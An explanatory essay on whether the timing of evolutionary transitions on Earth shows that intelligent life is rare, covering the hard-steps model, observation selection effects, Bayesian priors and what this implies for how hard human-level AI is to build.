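# Does the timing of evolution on Earth show that intelligent life is rare, and what would that say about how hard AI is?

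## Earth's timeline, the bias in our evidence, and the question about AI

Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old, and for nearly all of that time no living thing could have built a telescope or a computer. Later life depended on a small number of changes, called evolutionary transitions. They include the origin of life itself (abiogenesis), the origin of cells with a nucleus and mitochondria (eukaryogenesis), and the appearance of sex, animals and finally human intelligence. Several took hundreds of millions of years to arrive. Human intelligence appeared with perhaps a billion years left before the brightening Sun makes the planet unfit for complex life.

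In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter took this late arrival as evidence that human evolution depended on one or two events so improbable that most planets like Earth would become uninhabitable before they happened. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the dates of four transitions, and think we may be the only civilization in the observable universe. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose instead that each transition may have been likely, and may have come late only because the environment did not allow it sooner.

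The dispute also matters for artificial intelligence, because some philosophers and technologists treat the evolution of human intelligence as evidence that engineers can produce something similar. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this reasoning works only if evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### The sequence and its dates

Fossils and chemical traces in rock give only a latest possible date for a transition, because the organism existed by then and may have existed long before. Molecular clocks estimate dates from the genetic differences between living species, using fossils to calibrate how fast those differences build up. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, applied such a clock to the origin of complex cells. Dates in the table are in billions of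 years before the present, except in the last row.

| Event | Date | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Oceans form | 4.4–4.2 | Mills and colleagues allow 4.5–3.9 for the start of habitability, since meteorite impacts may have sterilized the early surface |
| First evidence of life | 4.1–3.5 | Carbon isotopes at the early end, microfossils and layered microbial mats at the late end |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Before 2.4–2.2 | Oxygen had become a lasting part of the air by then; the process itself may be hundreds of millions of years older |
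| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | 1.9–1.6 | Kay and colleagues put the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes at 1.80–1.67; the oldest fossils of this grade are 1.67–1.63 |
| Sex | By 1.2 | Fossil red algae; possibly as old as the last common ancestor of eukaryotes |
| Animals | At least 0.56 | Minimum age of the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.0002 | About 200,000 years ago; the earliest known artwork is about 80,000 years old |
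| End of habitability for complex life | 0.8–1.3 from now | Recent climate models give later dates, up to about 1.9 |

Some of these rows are more complicated than they look. Kay and colleagues find that the microbial lineage that became the host of the complex cell split from its nearest known relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago. It then acquired an internal skeleton, a system of membranes and a nucleus, and only around 2.2 billion years ago took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. This "step" lasted about a billion years, so treating it as a single event with a single date in a calculation greatly simplifies it.

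Sex may not belong on the list as a separate transition, because, as Mills and colleagues note, the last common ancestor of eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. (They also date the oldest fossils from any living eukaryote group to only 1.06 to 1.03 billion years ago, which is hard to reconcile with a date of 1.2 billion years for red algae.) Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count four transitions: life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. Mills and colleagues work with five candidates, leaving out sex and adding oxygen-producing photosynthesis and animals. In their version, the gaps between neighbouring events average 0.84 billion years, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. The two schools disagree about how to explain this roughly even spacing.

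The last number in the table is the least certain. As the Sun brightens and the Earth warms, rainwater carrying dissolved carbon dioxide reacts faster with rock, and the carbon ends up in sediment on the seafloor. If this reaction responds strongly to temperature, the air runs short of carbon dioxide and plants starve. If it responds weakly, the gas stays in the air and plants eventually overheat. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plant life would last only another 100 million years. A decade later Ken Caldeira and James Kasting raised the figure to between 0.9 and 1.5 billion years, and most later estimates are near the lower end of that range.

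Recent estimates of how long the biosphere will last are longer. Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, argued that land plants are more likely to die from overheating than from a lack of carbon dioxide, about 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran a three-dimensional climate model instead of the simpler ones in earlier studies. They estimated that carbon dioxide will fall below the usual limit for plants in 1.35 billion years, or in 1.84 billion if some plants can live on a tenth as much, and that heat will kill plants in 1.68 to 1.87 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) gives a default estimate of 1.86 billion years, which falls by nearly 300 million if reactions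 on the seafloor are strong.

The habitable window is the period in which a planet can support the life in question. For complex life on Earth, counting from the first oceans, the window is roughly 5 to 5.5 billion years long on older estimates of when it ends, and about 6 billion on the newest. Humans therefore appeared around four-fifths of the way through on the older estimates, and about seven-tenths of the way through on the longest new one. The difference is modest, and Graham and colleagues describe a longer future as only weak statistical evidence that fewer improbable steps lie in our past. These end dates are also limits for plants, and a planet that still has plants may not suit large animals. Shulman and Bostrom add that some other natural event could have closed the window sooner, especially for mammal-sized creatures.

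### Waiting times, and evidence that only winners see

To judge whether a transition was improbable, researchers usually assume that it happens at a constant rate, meaning that it has the same small chance of happening in every year in which it is possible, just as a die has the same chance of a six on every throw. The expected waiting time is one divided by the rate, so an event with a chance of one in ten billion per year has an expected waiting time of ten billion years. Any particular wait may be much shorter or longer. If the transition has been possible on a planet for four billion years without happening, the remaining wait is, on average, just as long as on a planet where it has only just become possible.

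On a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years, an event with an expected waiting time of 100 million years is practically certain to happen. With an expected wait of 10 billion years, it happens on about 39 percent of such planets, with 100 billion on about 5 percent, and with a trillion on about 0.5 percent. A transition needed for intelligent life is called a hard step if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable, and an easy step if its expected waiting time is short compared with that period. If intelligence needs several hard steps one after another, the chance that it evolves falls quickly with each added step.

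The constant rate is an idealization, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call it crude. For example, the amount of oxygen in the air has changed enormously over Earth's history, and an animal that needs oxygen could not have evolved before there was any. They keep the constant rate because it requires the fewest assumptions about biology.

The fact that the transitions happened on Earth does not rule out very long waiting times. Suppose a huge number of people each get one hour to open a combination lock by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. Everyone you hear from will have opened the lock, whether it had a single dial and almost everybody succeeded, or so many dials that only one person in a million did. To tell these cases apart, you would also need to know how many people failed, and you don't hear from them. The economist Robin Hanson devised a fuller version of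 this example with five locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote.

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where there are observers to see it. Every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on almost none. It will also find that everything intelligence required happened there, however unlikely it was. Shulman and Bostrom list nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life, and even the layout of the Solar System as things that could have required extraordinary luck.

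A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. After seeing the evidence, they update towards whichever hypothesis made it more likely, multiplying that hypothesis's odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation, which lets bats find their way by sound. Suppose you think it equally probable that echolocation exists on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets that resemble ours and have observers. You then learn that it exists on Earth. This was a hundred times as likely under the second hypothesis, so even odds become 100 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 99 percent.

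Intelligence evolved on every planet that has intelligent observers, whether it evolves easily or hardly ever. Finding that it evolved on ours was equally likely in either case, so it doesn't change the odds that intelligence evolves easily. Echolocation is informative because we could have existed and found that it had never evolved.

Not everyone agrees that we should leave our existence out of the calculation. On a rival rule, a hypothesis gets weight in proportion to how many observers like us it predicts, so the fact that we exist very strongly favours easy evolution. Even without that rule, the selection effect has limits. It guarantees that every transition needed for our evolution happened before we arrived, but not that any of them happened early, or that crows and octopuses, which are not our ancestors, became clever too. Early transitions and clever animals outside our ancestry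 can therefore still count as evidence.

### From blind evolution to engineers

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since the 1970s that animal and human minds should make us confident about machine minds. He draws a comparison with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible well before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers outlined the argument: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

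Shulman and Bostrom, who mean by human-level AI a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, break the middle of this argument into smaller pieces:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build human-level AI.
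4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

They take the first premise as established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs a reason, independent of evolution, to trust engineers' abilities. That reason can't be too strong, because someone who expected AI researchers to solve even problems that natural selection couldn't wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. A second version of the argument has engineers rerun evolution on fast computers, which raises the question of how much computation that would take, but it depends on the second premise just as much.

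The selection effect threatens the second premise. To show how, Shulman and Bostrom describe two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, because there are many simple algorithms for intelligence. Most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Human-level intelligence evolves only by extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

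The second figure is deliberately absurd. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>24</sup> stars, and even if every one had a living planet, the chance of a single intelligent species among them would be about 1 in 10<sup>976</sup>. Under Hard Intelligence, intelligent life would realistically arise only in a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, perhaps an infinite one, which some cosmological theories allow. But its few inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, just as the many inhabitants of the other scenario would. If they reasoned as Chalmers does, they would be wrong about how easily evolution had produced intelligence.

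This problem is easy to miss in Moravec's comparison with flight. Flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, none of which are our ancestors. Our existence didn't depend on any of these origins, so they are good evidence that flight is not a fluke. Human-level intelligence has, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once, in our own lineage, where we were bound to find it.

None of this shows that Hard Intelligence is true, and there are many possibilities between the two scenarios. Intelligence would already be rare if it had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving on each planet with life. Rarity alone also wouldn't mean that AI is hard to build. If the origin of life was fantastically improbable and everything after it was easy, intelligent species would be very rare, but this wouldn't matter to engineers, who don't have to create life first. Shulman and Bostrom similarly point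 out that engineers don't have to reinvent the molecules that power a cell, because computers run on electricity. A hard step in the design of the neuron, or somewhere between apes and humans, would be more worrying because it might involve what engineers are trying to build. The implications for AI therefore depend on whether evolution had any hard steps, where they occurred, and whether engineers would have to repeat them.

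## The hard-steps model: why rare events would look evenly spaced and late

The best-known argument that evolution had hard steps relies only on dates. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, Carter (1983) noted that life on Earth had taken about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilization. He took the time Earth could support life to be the roughly 10 billion years in all that the Sun would burn hydrogen steadily, so we appeared about halfway through. Carter found it odd that two unrelated processes should take nearly the same time. Evolution is slow for reasons to do with the complexity of living things, while stars last a long time because gravity is weak.

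### Three possibilities

Nobody can calculate from biology how long intelligence should take to evolve. Carter considered three possibilities for the expected time, meaning the average time it would take on planets like Earth that stayed habitable forever.

If the expected time for intelligence to evolve is much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, most planets like Earth produce intelligence early, and we should find ourselves orbiting a young star. But the Sun is middle-aged, and Carter couldn't think of a reason for such a long delay, so he rejected this possibility.

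If the expected time for intelligent life to evolve is about equal to the Sun's lifetime, our late arrival makes sense, but only because two unrelated processes happen to take about the same time. Carter thought this too much of a coincidence to take seriously unless evidence ruled out both alternatives, that the expected time is much shorter or much longer.

Carter kept the possibility that the expected time for intelligence to evolve is much longer than the Sun's lifetime. In that case, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it evolves in time, there is no reason for it to evolve with much time to spare, so observers would typically find that evolution had used up a large part of the time available, as it has on Earth.

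He rejects a match between the two times because he judges it unlikely beforehand, although the dates themselves fit a match very well. If the expected time could have fallen anywhere in a range of ten orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of landing within a factor of two of the Sun's lifetime. That counts against a match but doesn't exclude it, and anyone who thinks the plausible range is narrower will find the coincidence less surprising.

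Watson (2008) extended Carter's model. *Life as Rarity in the Cosmos* (Centauri Dreams, 2008), an article about Watson's paper, gives another reason to doubt that intelligence is merely slow to evolve. If it were, it should already have evolved on planets somewhat older than ours, but we see no sign of it. This assumes that we would notice older civilizations if they existed. Carter's rejection of a short expected time for intelligence to evolve can also be challenged, since Mills and colleagues think that environmental changes delayed us.

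When Carter presented his argument, the astronomer W. H. McCrea remarked that evolution almost seemed to be anticipating a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future end of habitability had no influence on our past development. The deadline only limits which planets ever have observers. If planets stayed habitable forever, intelligent life would eventually become far more common, and most civilizations would appear much later than ours did.

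### Why the chance grows as a power of time

Carter estimated that natural selection could bring about major changes in a species like ours in under 100,000 years, even with advantages of only about 1 percent. At that rate, evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if selection had always favoured traits leading to humans. But selection favours whatever helps an organism in its present surroundings, which keep changing. Whether a lineage acquires the next trait on the way to intelligence is therefore largely a matter of luck, so Carter modelled each such step as having a constant chance of happening per unit of time. He thought the expected wait was short for eyes and much longer for wings.

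If a single step happens at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it happens within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is very close to λ*t* when the expected wait, 1/λ, is much longer than *t*. With an expected wait of 100 billion years, the step happens on about 1 percent of planets in the first billion years, and on nearly another 1 percent in each of the next four. Among planets where it happens within 5 billion years, the dates are spread almost evenly over that period.

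Now suppose intelligence needs two hard steps in a fixed order. A planet succeeds by time *t* if the first step happens at some moment and the second happens later, but before *t*. Every such pair of moments is about equally likely. On a graph with one moment on each axis, the allowed pairs fill a triangle with an area of *t*<sup>2</sup>/2, so the chance of success is about λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>*t*<sup>2</sup>/2. The same reasoning for *n* hard steps gives a chance of about

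λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub> × *t*<sup>n</sup>/*n*!

where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Doubling the available time doubles the chance of completing one hard step, but it multiplies the chance of completing four by sixteen. Easy steps hardly affect this, except that the time they take comes out of the time available for the hard ones.

Observers exist only on planets where all *n* steps happen within the habitable window, of length *T*. Among those planets, the fraction that finish by an earlier time *t* is (*t*/*T*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This fraction doesn't depend on the steps' rates, because they multiply the chance of finishing by *t* and the chance of finishing by *T* equally. For example, if two steps each have an expected wait of 100 times the window, about one planet in 20,000 completes both. If each wait is 1,000 times the window, about one in 2 million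 does. Successful planets are a hundred times rarer in the second case, but the steps on them happen at the same times on average.

The dates of the steps are spread like *n* points placed at random on a line of length *T*. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, and by symmetry each piece has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The first piece is the wait for the first step, and the last is the habitable time left after intelligence appears. So, on average, the time left is as long as the gap between any two neighbouring hard steps.

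Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrated this result with his five-lock example. You have one hour to open the locks in order. They have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so every lock takes ten times as long on average as the one before. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. Hanson worked out how the hour is divided up in those rare successes:

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour |
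|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take nearly their usual time. The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but in the successful attempts both take about a quarter of an hour, and about a quarter of an hour is left at the end. Someone who saw only the successes could use the times to separate the easy locks from the hard ones, but not to work out which of the last two was harder.

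The same mathematics has a well-tested use in medicine. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers introduced it in 1953 to explain cancer, which needs several mutations in one cell, each expected to take much longer than a human lifetime. Human cancers typically need six or seven such mutations. The risk rises with age as a power law, and researchers sometimes estimate the number of mutations from the exponent. They can do this because they see many patients, whereas we know of only one planet where intelligence evolved.

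### How many steps?

Carter's first estimate used only the leftover time. If the window was 10 billion years long and about half of it remained, the leftover time matched the average for one hard step. With two steps, at least half the window would remain on 25 percent of successful planets, and with five steps, on only 3 percent. Carter concluded that there had been one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as candidates.

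This surprised Carter because new features that looked necessary for civilization, such as the placenta, seemed to have appeared every hundred million years or so, which suggested dozens of hard steps. He considered two possible explanations. Some unforeseen overheating or cooling might end the habitable window much sooner than the Sun's lifetime implied, or many of the apparently necessary features might not have been necessary. He preferred the second explanation, and could see no reason why civilization shouldn't have arisen among egg-laying animals. Later climate research supported the first, since most models now predict that the window will end in one or two billion years instead of five.

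The estimated number of hard steps is higher if less of the habitable window remains. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and 1.1 billion remain, a fifth of it is left, which is the average for four hard steps. Watson's best guess is also four, with an upper limit of about ten. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, used a window of about 6 billion years with 1 billion left and put the number between four and eight. He settled on five steps if all our evolution took place on Earth, and six if life began on Mars. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, Waltham later found that models with up to 12 steps fall within a 95 percent confidence interval.

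The estimates vary so much because the time left after the last hard step is weak evidence of how many steps there were. If *n* hard steps fit within a window of length *T*, the chance that more than a given time *x* remains is (1 − *x*/*T*)<sup>n</sup>. With seven steps, 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21 percent, of successful planets would have at least a fifth of the window left, as Earth does. With twelve steps, 7 percent would. With a single step, 20 percent would have a fifth of the window or less left. None of these percentages is small enough to rule out one, seven or twelve steps with any confidence.

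The newest climate estimates, which concern how long plants can survive, again lower the estimated number of hard steps. With 1.8 billion years left in a window of about 6 billion, the best fit is between two and three steps. Only 8 percent of planets with seven steps would have at least that much time left, and about 1 percent of those with twelve.

Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps separately from two gaps, using a window of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years they assumed were left gave 3.9 hard steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gave 12.5, with a range from 5.7 to 26. They took a middle estimate of at least six. Individual gaps vary so much that the two results conflict less than they seem to. If there were four hard steps, the first would happen within 0.4 billion years on about a quarter of the planets that completed all four in time.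 For this reason, Hanson (1998) argued in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life begins easily.

### Does the spacing support the model?

The dates of earlier transitions provide a second check. The gaps between the five common candidates on Mills and colleagues' list average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The shortest gap is 0.5 to 0.6 billion years and the longest is 1.1 to 1.4 billion. In 2007, Carter found similar spacing in a list by the palaeontologist J. William Schopf that also includes the origin of sex. Its gaps range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years and average about 0.8 billion, close to the billion years that Carter thought remained.

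Mills and colleagues reject the hard-steps model but accept that this pattern makes it more plausible. However, Hanson and Watson had both proposed using roughly even spacing to identify which transitions were hard steps. If researchers use spacing to choose their candidates, they can't then treat it as independent evidence. They also choose how many candidates to list, and listing twice as many events over the same 4 billion years would roughly halve the average gap, whether or not any of the events was improbable. A more independent check is to compare the average gap with the time left before the window closes. The two match only roughly, since estimates of the time left run from 0.8 to 1.9 billion years.

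Hard steps are also evenly spaced only on average. On any one planet, they happen at random times, so some gaps are usually long and others very short. With four gaps between hard steps, the longest would be at most three times the shortest only about 10 percent of the time. The five common candidates are therefore spaced a little more evenly than the model predicts. This could be luck or a result of how researchers picked them.

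The four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use are less evenly spaced. In one of their main calculations, the waits are 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years, with 1.0 billion left over. The model can fit this list as easily as the more regular one, so the spacing is weak evidence for the model.

Tight bunching would be stronger evidence against the model. With four hard steps in a 5.5-billion-year window, all four would fall within a single billion years only about 2 percent of the time. Spacing can therefore help rule out long lists of recent candidate steps. Hanson inferred that our ancestors passed at most one hard step in the last hundred million years.

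His full count depended on which transitions he included. He first noted about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record. He then allowed for transitions that might have happened before they left visible traces, and arrived at seven to nine hard steps with a typical gap of 0.3 billion years. He pointed out that this could be tested, because it implied that Earth should stay habitable for only about another 0.3 billion years. Current estimates of that remaining time are about three to six times longer, which is evidence against gaps that short, though one unusually long gap would not be very strange.

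Even the rule against bunching has exceptions. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, models disasters that can undo a step. If a new kind of organism is rare and likely to be wiped out, the next step will tend to come soon on the planets that succeed, because the organism has usually died out before a late step can happen. A short gap could then follow a very improbable step.

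### Delays, single chances and combinations

Hanson and colleagues extend the model to three kinds of event that don't fit the picture of a constant rate.

A delay is a fixed period that every planet must go through, and it shortens the time available for hard steps. If the environment made hard steps impossible for the first 2.5 billion years, a 5.5-billion-year window would shrink to 3 billion. With 1.1 billion years left, the best fit would fall from four steps to between one and two. In 2007 Carter considered a more extreme version, in which the time available for hard steps began only when oxygen became plentiful, within the last billion years or so. That would return his estimate to the original one or two steps. He preferred to treat the rise of oxygen as a result of earlier hard steps, which keeps the window long, so the count depends partly on whether life or geology controlled the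 oxygen.

A try-once step either succeeds immediately or fails for good. For example, a planet may need to form with the right chemistry, or early life may need to stabilize the climate before killing itself off. If only one planet in a million passes such a step, intelligent life becomes a million times rarer, but the timing of evolution on the planets that pass doesn't change. We therefore can't detect try-once steps by using that timing to count hard steps, and intelligent life could be very rare even if the count were zero.

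One event can also count as several steps. Hanson and colleagues imagine a species that needs the right eye, hand, leg and stomach at the same time. If the number of available designs for each part grows steadily, the chance of getting the right combination can rise as the fourth power of time, as it would with four separate hard steps. So even if the dates did point to six steps, there might be fewer than six events to find. The leftover time would reflect all six steps, but the fossil record would show fewer gaps between events.

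### Why aren't we orbiting a longer-lived star?

If planets around red dwarfs were as suitable as ours and stayed habitable throughout their stars' lives, the power law implies that almost all intelligent observers would live around red dwarfs, but we don't. Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that typically last about a trillion years, roughly 200 times as long as Earth's habitable window. Each planet would therefore be about 200<sup>2</sup>, or 40,000, times as likely as Earth to complete two hard steps, and more than a billion times as likely to complete four. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the advantage at between 10,000 and 10 billion times, depending on the number of transitions.

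Most of those trillion years are still to come, since the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. So the main puzzle is why we exist so early. Hanson and colleagues combined the power law with estimates of when stars form and how long they last. They found that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays suitable for life for more than 50 billion years.

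This compares us with civilizations that don't exist yet, and not everyone accepts that we should reason as if we were a random pick from all observers who will ever live. If we compare ourselves only with civilizations that have already appeared, the puzzle is much smaller. With four hard steps, a planet habitable for 10 billion years is about 24 times as likely to have produced intelligence as one habitable for 4.5 billion.

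Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for intelligent life than Earth. There are independent reasons to suspect this, since many of these planets probably keep the same side facing their star, and flares may damage their atmospheres or any life on the surface. If someone already thought it as likely as not that such planets are unsuitable, the fact that we don't live on one would lower the probability of the hard-steps model by at most about a factor of two. But anyone who accepts the model and thinks that we should be typical observers has to be nearly certain that these planets are unsuitable. Evidence that complex life does well around red dwarfs would therefore be a serious problem for that view. Finding microbes there would be a smaller problem, because the obstacle might come at a later stage.

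Hanson and colleagues object that this kind of answer assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's. Planets covered by oceans, for example, might avoid many of the problems that people expect around red dwarfs. Hanson and colleagues instead propose that some civilizations expand very quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from evolving there. Under this proposal, we are early because civilizations like ours can appear only before others fill the universe, however long red dwarfs last.

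Their model estimates how often expanding civilizations appear, how fast they spread, and what power of time their numbers grow with. They base the power on the number of hard steps, and estimate the frequency by treating our own date as a typical starting date for such a civilization. The speed has to be very high, because slowly growing regions would look large in our sky, and we see none. A civilization that spreads at close to the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that could have revealed it. On these assumptions, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and we could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

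That is a lot to infer from our early date and the fact that we see no other civilizations. Hanson and colleagues need expanding civilizations to explain our early date because they assume both that intelligence takes several hard steps and that long-lived planets are suitable for it. If either assumption is wrong, most of the puzzle disappears. For example, if intelligence evolves easily, it will appear on almost every suitable planet within the first few billion years, and a planet that lasts for a trillion years is hardly more likely to produce it than ours.

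## How improbable the steps were: the Bayesian estimate and its dependence on priors

Earlier researchers assumed that evolution had hard steps and used the dates to count them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead picked the transitions and used the dates to estimate the expected waiting time for each. They concluded that these times probably exceed Earth's habitable window, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates support only part of this conclusion, and the rest comes from the prior.

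### What the dates can show

The calculation starts with a prior for the expected time of each transition and updates it on Earth's dates. Each combination of expected times gains or loses weight according to its likelihood, which is how probable Earth's dates would be if that combination were true. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

If a transition has an expected time of β, the probability density for a wait of *t* is (1/β)e<sup>−t/β</sup>. For several transitions in a row, the densities multiply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then correct for the selection effect by dividing by the chance that all the transitions finish within the habitable window *L*:

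likelihood = (1/β<sub>1</sub>)e<sup>−t<sub>1</sub>/β<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × (1/β<sub>n</sub>)e<sup>−t<sub>n</sub>/β<sub>n</sub></sup> ÷ P(all *n* finish within *L*)

To illustrate the effect of the division, suppose intelligence needed only one transition, which happened 4.2 billion years into a 5.2-billion-year window. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the transition happens within the 100 million years centred on that date.

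| Expected time (billion years) | Planets where it happens within the window | Chance of Earth's date, all planets | Chance of Earth's date, successful planets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 65% | 0.86% | 1.34% |
| 10 | 41% | 0.66% | 1.62% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.10% | 1.89% |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | about 1 in 2 billion | practically zero | 1.92% |

Without the correction, an expected time of about 4 billion years fits best, and very long times fit very poorly. With the correction, the fit keeps improving as the step gets harder, but by less and less. An infinitely hard step fits Earth's date about 13 times better than an expected time of 1 billion years, but only 1.4 times better than one of 5 billion. Expected times of 100 billion years and infinity fit almost equally well, because in both cases the few successes are spread nearly evenly over the window.

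So a late date is good evidence that a step wasn't quick, but it can't put an upper limit on how hard the step was. The same is true of longer sequences, because the likelihood approaches *n*!/*L*<sup>n</sup> rather than zero as the expected times of *n* transitions grow without limit.

### A prior covering 24 orders of magnitude

The dates set no upper limit on the expected time for a step, so the prior has to set one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude the same weight, so an expected time between 1 and 10 billion years is as probable as one between 1 and 10 million years. They chose it because biologists can't yet estimate even the order of magnitude of these times.

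A log-uniform prior also gives the same answer whether researchers describe a transition by its expected time or by its rate. With a uniform prior, the answer depends on that choice. Treating all expected times up to some huge maximum as equally likely puts nearly all the weight on very hard transitions, while treating all rates up to some huge maximum as equally likely puts nearly all of it on very easy ones.

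A log-uniform prior still needs limits. The lower limit is 10<sup>−14</sup> billion years, or about five minutes, which roughly matches how fast bacteria can divide. The upper limit is 10<sup>10</sup> billion years for each transition. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that this figure is arbitrary, but they wanted a large one because a transition could be very unlikely. If it needs *N* particular yes-or-no features at once, and selection doesn't favour any of them separately, the chance of getting the right combination by luck is 1 in 2<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred features.

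They think the origin of complex cells could have been like this. A microbe had to take in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, but the machinery cells now use to swallow things exists only in complex cells. The first such cell may also have needed new defences against stray DNA from the bacterium before the damage killed off its descendants. If useful intermediate forms existed, however, selection could have built up the features one at a time, and the transition might have been fairly quick. Nobody knows which is right, and the wide prior is meant to cover both possibilities.

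### How much of the result is prior

The table shows how much probability falls on expected times for the steps that are short enough to give a planet like Earth a better than 1 percent chance of producing intelligence in time, and how much falls on times that give it a better than one in a trillion chance. The calculation uses a window of 5.2 billion years and dates the first oceans to 4.2 billion years ago, life to 3.8 billion, complex cells to 1.8 billion, sex to 1.2 billion and intelligence to today.

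| Transitions | Chance above 1%: prior | Chance above 1%: posterior | Chance above 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>: prior | Chance above 1 in 10<sup>12</sup>: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 51% | 5.9% |
| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start with a pessimistic prior. With four transitions, they give 82 percent of the weight to intelligence having less than a 1 percent chance before they use any dates. Listing more transitions makes the prior more pessimistic, because each added transition could be extremely hard.

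The drop from 18 percent to 0.03 percent makes the dates look important partly because much of the 18 percent was on expected times of minutes, years or millennia, which nobody would have defended for transitions that took hundreds of millions of years. If the lower limit had been 10 million years instead of five minutes, the posterior would hardly have changed, but the prior would have been closer to it and the dates would have seemed less important.

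The upper limit of the prior matters much more. In the single-step example, with the date unchanged, the posterior probability that intelligence had a better than 1 percent chance of evolving is 88 percent if the prior ends at 1,000 billion years, 23 percent if it ends at 10<sup>10</sup> billion, and 11 percent if it ends at 10<sup>20</sup> billion.

The published figures also seem to contain a mistake. If two transitions have expected times of at most 10<sup>10</sup> billion years each, the chance of completing both in time can't be lower than about 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>. Yet the paper puts 32 percent of the posterior for life and intelligence on chances below 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The results look more like they came from a prior that extends to about 10<sup>20</sup> billion years. Redoing the calculation for these two transitions with the stated limit gives about 7 percent instead of 2.6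 percent. Intelligence would still probably be rare on this prior, but less overwhelmingly so.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also asked how low the upper limit would have to be to change their conclusion. For three transitions, they found that the limit would have to be about 40 billion years for the posterior to give even a 10 percent probability that the chance of intelligence is above 10 percent. For that probability to reach 50 percent, the limit would have to be about 6 billion years, barely longer than the habitable window. They consider such limits unrealistically small.

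These thresholds are probably too strict, apparently because of the same mistake. For two transitions, the paper gives a limit of 10<sup>4.8</sup> billion years for putting 10 percent of the posterior on a better than 1 percent chance. Redoing the calculation gives more than 10<sup>8</sup> billion years. A sceptic would still need to rule out very long expected times, but far fewer than the published figures imply.

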